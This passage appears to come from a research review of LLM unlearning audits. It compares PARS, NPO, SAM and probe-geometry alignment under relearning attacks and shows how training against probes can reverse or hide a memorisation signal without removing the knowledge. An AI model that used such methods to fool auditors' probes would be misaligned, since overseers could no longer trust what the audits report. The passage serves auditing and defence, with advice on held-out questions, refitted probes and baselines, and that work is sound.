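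| Test | NPO before | NPO after | SAM before | SAM after | PARS before | PARS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, knowledge | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE news, verbatim | 0.3 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| TOFU | 18.6 | 20.4 | – | – | 13.0 | 20.4 |

On MUSE, PARS ended with less recovered material on both tests, and its retain-set score almost matched NPO's (41.7 against 41.8). The difference was clearest on the verbatim test, where PARS scored 26.8 after the attack, 35% lower than SAM's 41.3. The paper's text reports reductions of 61% in the verbatim score and 19% in the knowledge score, but its table supports only 35% and 10%.

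On TOFU, PARS had forgotten more than NPO before the attack, but the attack removed that whole advantage. PARS's score rose by 7.4 points and NPO's by 1.8, leaving both at 20.4. Training against decoders therefore made the model look better before the attack but didn't improve the result after it.

Two other TOFU measurements suggest that PARS changed how the model treats the answers more than it erased them. PARS scored 73.7 for leakage within 64 sampled answers to each question, not far below NPO's 75.9 and the original model's 84.3. The experimenters also used Min-K%++, which tests whether a text was in the training data by measuring how improbable its least likely tokens are under the model. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but one so far from all the others probably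 indicates distortion. Scoring a retain-only model would show what is normal for a model that was never trained on the text.

The relearning tests also lack a retain-only model, so some of the increase may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. This affects the estimate of how much knowledge came back more than the comparison between methods, since all the models went through the same attack.

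### When a probe is wrong every time

Rupa and Andy trained models against their linear probe for memorised text. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, compares the hidden states for each memorised passage with those for a matching passage that the model hasn't memorised. At each layer, it penalises only the part of the difference that lies along the probe's direction:

L = L_clean + λ · Σ (ŵ·[h(memorised) − h(matching)])²

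L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean text, ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over layers and pairs. Rupa and Andy refitted the probe at regular intervals during training, so ŵ could follow changes in the model.

In one test on Pythia-70M, the probe's accuracy at the deepest layer fell to 0%. This looks like complete erasure, but a two-way probe with nothing to read should score about 50%. A probe that is wrong every time becomes right every time if someone reverses its answers. Rupa and Andy therefore also report a corrected accuracy:

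corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

By this measure, 0% becomes 100%, and they conclude that alignment reversed the readout without removing the signal. Raw accuracy was below chance at every scale they tested. The Pythia-70M figure in the table comes from a separate run of the leave-one-out test, averaged over four seeds.

| Model | Layers | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
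| Small test model | 4 | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 and 28 | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The correction can change which method looks best. On the small test model, Rupa and Andy also tried aligning the whole hidden state rather than one direction. The highest raw accuracy at any layer was 69.4% with this broader method and 65.0% with probe-geometry alignment at λ = 0.1, so the narrower method looked slightly better. After correction, the figures were 69.4% and 81.1%, which put the broader method ahead.

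Corrected accuracy needs its own baseline because it can never fall below 50%. A probe that guesses on 14 independent cases averages 50% raw accuracy but about 60% corrected accuracy, because scores below 50% are flipped to the same distance above it. The highest corrected accuracy across five independent layers would average about 71%. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels gives a suitable threshold for judging whether a score could be due to chance. For Mistral-7B, a corrected accuracy of 58.3% is therefore weak evidence that anything remains.

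Shuffled labels can't account for a bias that alignment may create. Let dᵢ be the difference between the hidden states for the two passages in pair *i*, and suppose that alignment makes the differences for seven pairs add up to zero. If the experimenter leaves out any pair *j*, the other six differences add up to −dⱼ, so a probe that uses their average as its direction will get pair *j* backwards. Raw accuracy would be 0% and corrected accuracy 100%, even though the memorised passages would no longer differ consistently from the others.

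Shuffling the labels would miss this effect because it breaks the balance between the pairs. The effect may explain only part of the reversal, because Rupa and Andy used logistic regression rather than an average difference, and alignment doesn't have to balance the pairs exactly. They could check by testing the probe on passages not used in the alignment. Reversing the probe's answers would help on those passages only if the model still represented memorised passages in a common way.

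Training new probes on the aligned model didn't resolve the question either. Rupa and Andy fitted six probes to the small test model: four logistic regressions and two small neural networks. None had a raw accuracy above 66.1% at any layer. But at the deepest layer, one logistic regression scored 15%, which would be 85% with its predictions reversed, while the neural networks scored 36% and 38%. An auditor who refits a probe therefore still has to check for accuracy below chance.

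These results don't show whether alignment prevents recovery, because Rupa and Andy ran their relearning tests on models edited to suppress a secret, not on the aligned models. The missing test matters because a later version of the alignment method reportedly hid the signal from refitted probes in Pythia-70M without making the model forget the memorised text, reducing recall by only 0.39 nats.

### What could explain the different outcomes?

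The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for their results.

| Design | J-Access penalty | PARS | Probe-geometry alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training acts on | Vocabulary scores for the targets | Decoders for the whole vocabulary | One probe direction per layer |
| Does the readout adapt? | Not specified in the main text | Yes, the objective requires the best decoders | Yes, at regular intervals |
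| Layers | Middle to late | Four | Several or all |
| Attack | Fine-tuning on some authors, testing on others | 75 steps on part of the forget set | None on the aligned models |
| Recovery | Rose | Fell on MUSE, matched NPO on TOFU | Unknown |

Refitting is a plausible advantage of PARS, but the alignment experiment shows that it isn't enough, because the probe there also adapted and its readings still ended up below chance. PARS also acts on far more of the hidden state. The best decoder can use any direction that helps predict any token, whereas the alignment loss compares two groups of passages along one direction per layer. Aligning the whole hidden state gave a better corrected result, which supports this explanation, although that experiment measured only probe accuracy.

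How much of the network the training covers may also matter. Rupa and Andy applied their alignment to only three of the small model's 32 attention heads, chosen because they contributed most to recall. This suppressed the secrets but left the probe's highest accuracy between 83.3% and 89.4%, compared with 77.8% to 81.1%, after correction, under full alignment. PARS covers only four layers, all in the second half of the network, so it may leave traces in the earlier layers.

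Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason why a change inside the model may not last. In a simplified mathematical model of relearning, the share of an unlearned change that fine-tuning reverses along direction *k* after *T* steps is roughly

1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² measures how much the hidden states vary along that direction, and *c* is a constant. If one direction has a tenth of another's standard deviation, fine-tuning needs about a hundred times more steps to reverse a change along it than along the other. Training against a probe might mainly change the directions with the most variation, because they are easiest for the probe to use. A short attack would then restore those directions first. None of the three experiments measured which directions the training changed.

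The strength of the attack also affects the comparison. Seventy-five attack steps erased the difference between PARS and NPO on TOFU, and a longer attack might do the same on MUSE. A full recovery curve would show whether PARS prevents the text from returning or only delays it.

Training can also change the hidden states without using a probe. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added to SimNPO a contrastive term that reshapes the hidden states, and tested it on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The attack fine-tuned each model on 40 of the 400 forget-set questions for 64 steps. The recovery score was how far, on average, the probability of the right answers moved back towards the original model's level, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. With the contrastive term, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.23 on average and was lower in all three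 seeds. The test included the 40 questions used in the attack, so some of the remaining recovery was direct relearning.

### What should an auditor keep back or refit?

Once a developer has trained a model against a readout, the readout's score on the training questions is no longer an independent test, but an auditor can hold some questions out of that training. With TOFU, the developer might unlearn all 20 authors but apply the readout penalty to only ten, leaving the other ten for the audit. If the readings fell only for the penalized ten, the training probably hid those answers without removing whatever made the other ten authors' answers accessible.

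Keeping layers back is less useful on its own, because neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the auditor should also use a different kind of test. If a model was trained against J-Access, for example, the auditor could test it with a fresh truth probe and activation patching. The developer shouldn't receive scores from these tests after every training run, because repeatedly adjusting the model in response would amount to training against them too.

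The auditor should fit the fresh probe to the finished model, with new labels and held-out questions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) supports this step, although it studied toxic language rather than forgotten facts. After a model was trained against a set of probes, how well those probes still worked depended on the training method, but retrained probes consistently regained high accuracy. An old probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

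The auditor should also run the same fitting and correction on a retain-only model. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), an audit of unlearning methods, similarly argues that a score near chance means little until a reference model establishes what chance is. For a two-way probe, the auditor should report raw and corrected accuracy, each with its own baseline. A four-choice probe that scores well below 25% also deserves investigation, but reversing its prediction rules out one letter without identifying the right one.

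If the developer has trained against internal readings, the auditor should run a relearning attack even when every fresh probe fails to find the knowledge. The correlation between J-Access and recovery was measured on models not trained to lower J-Access, so it isn't evidence of how a model trained that way will respond to fine-tuning.
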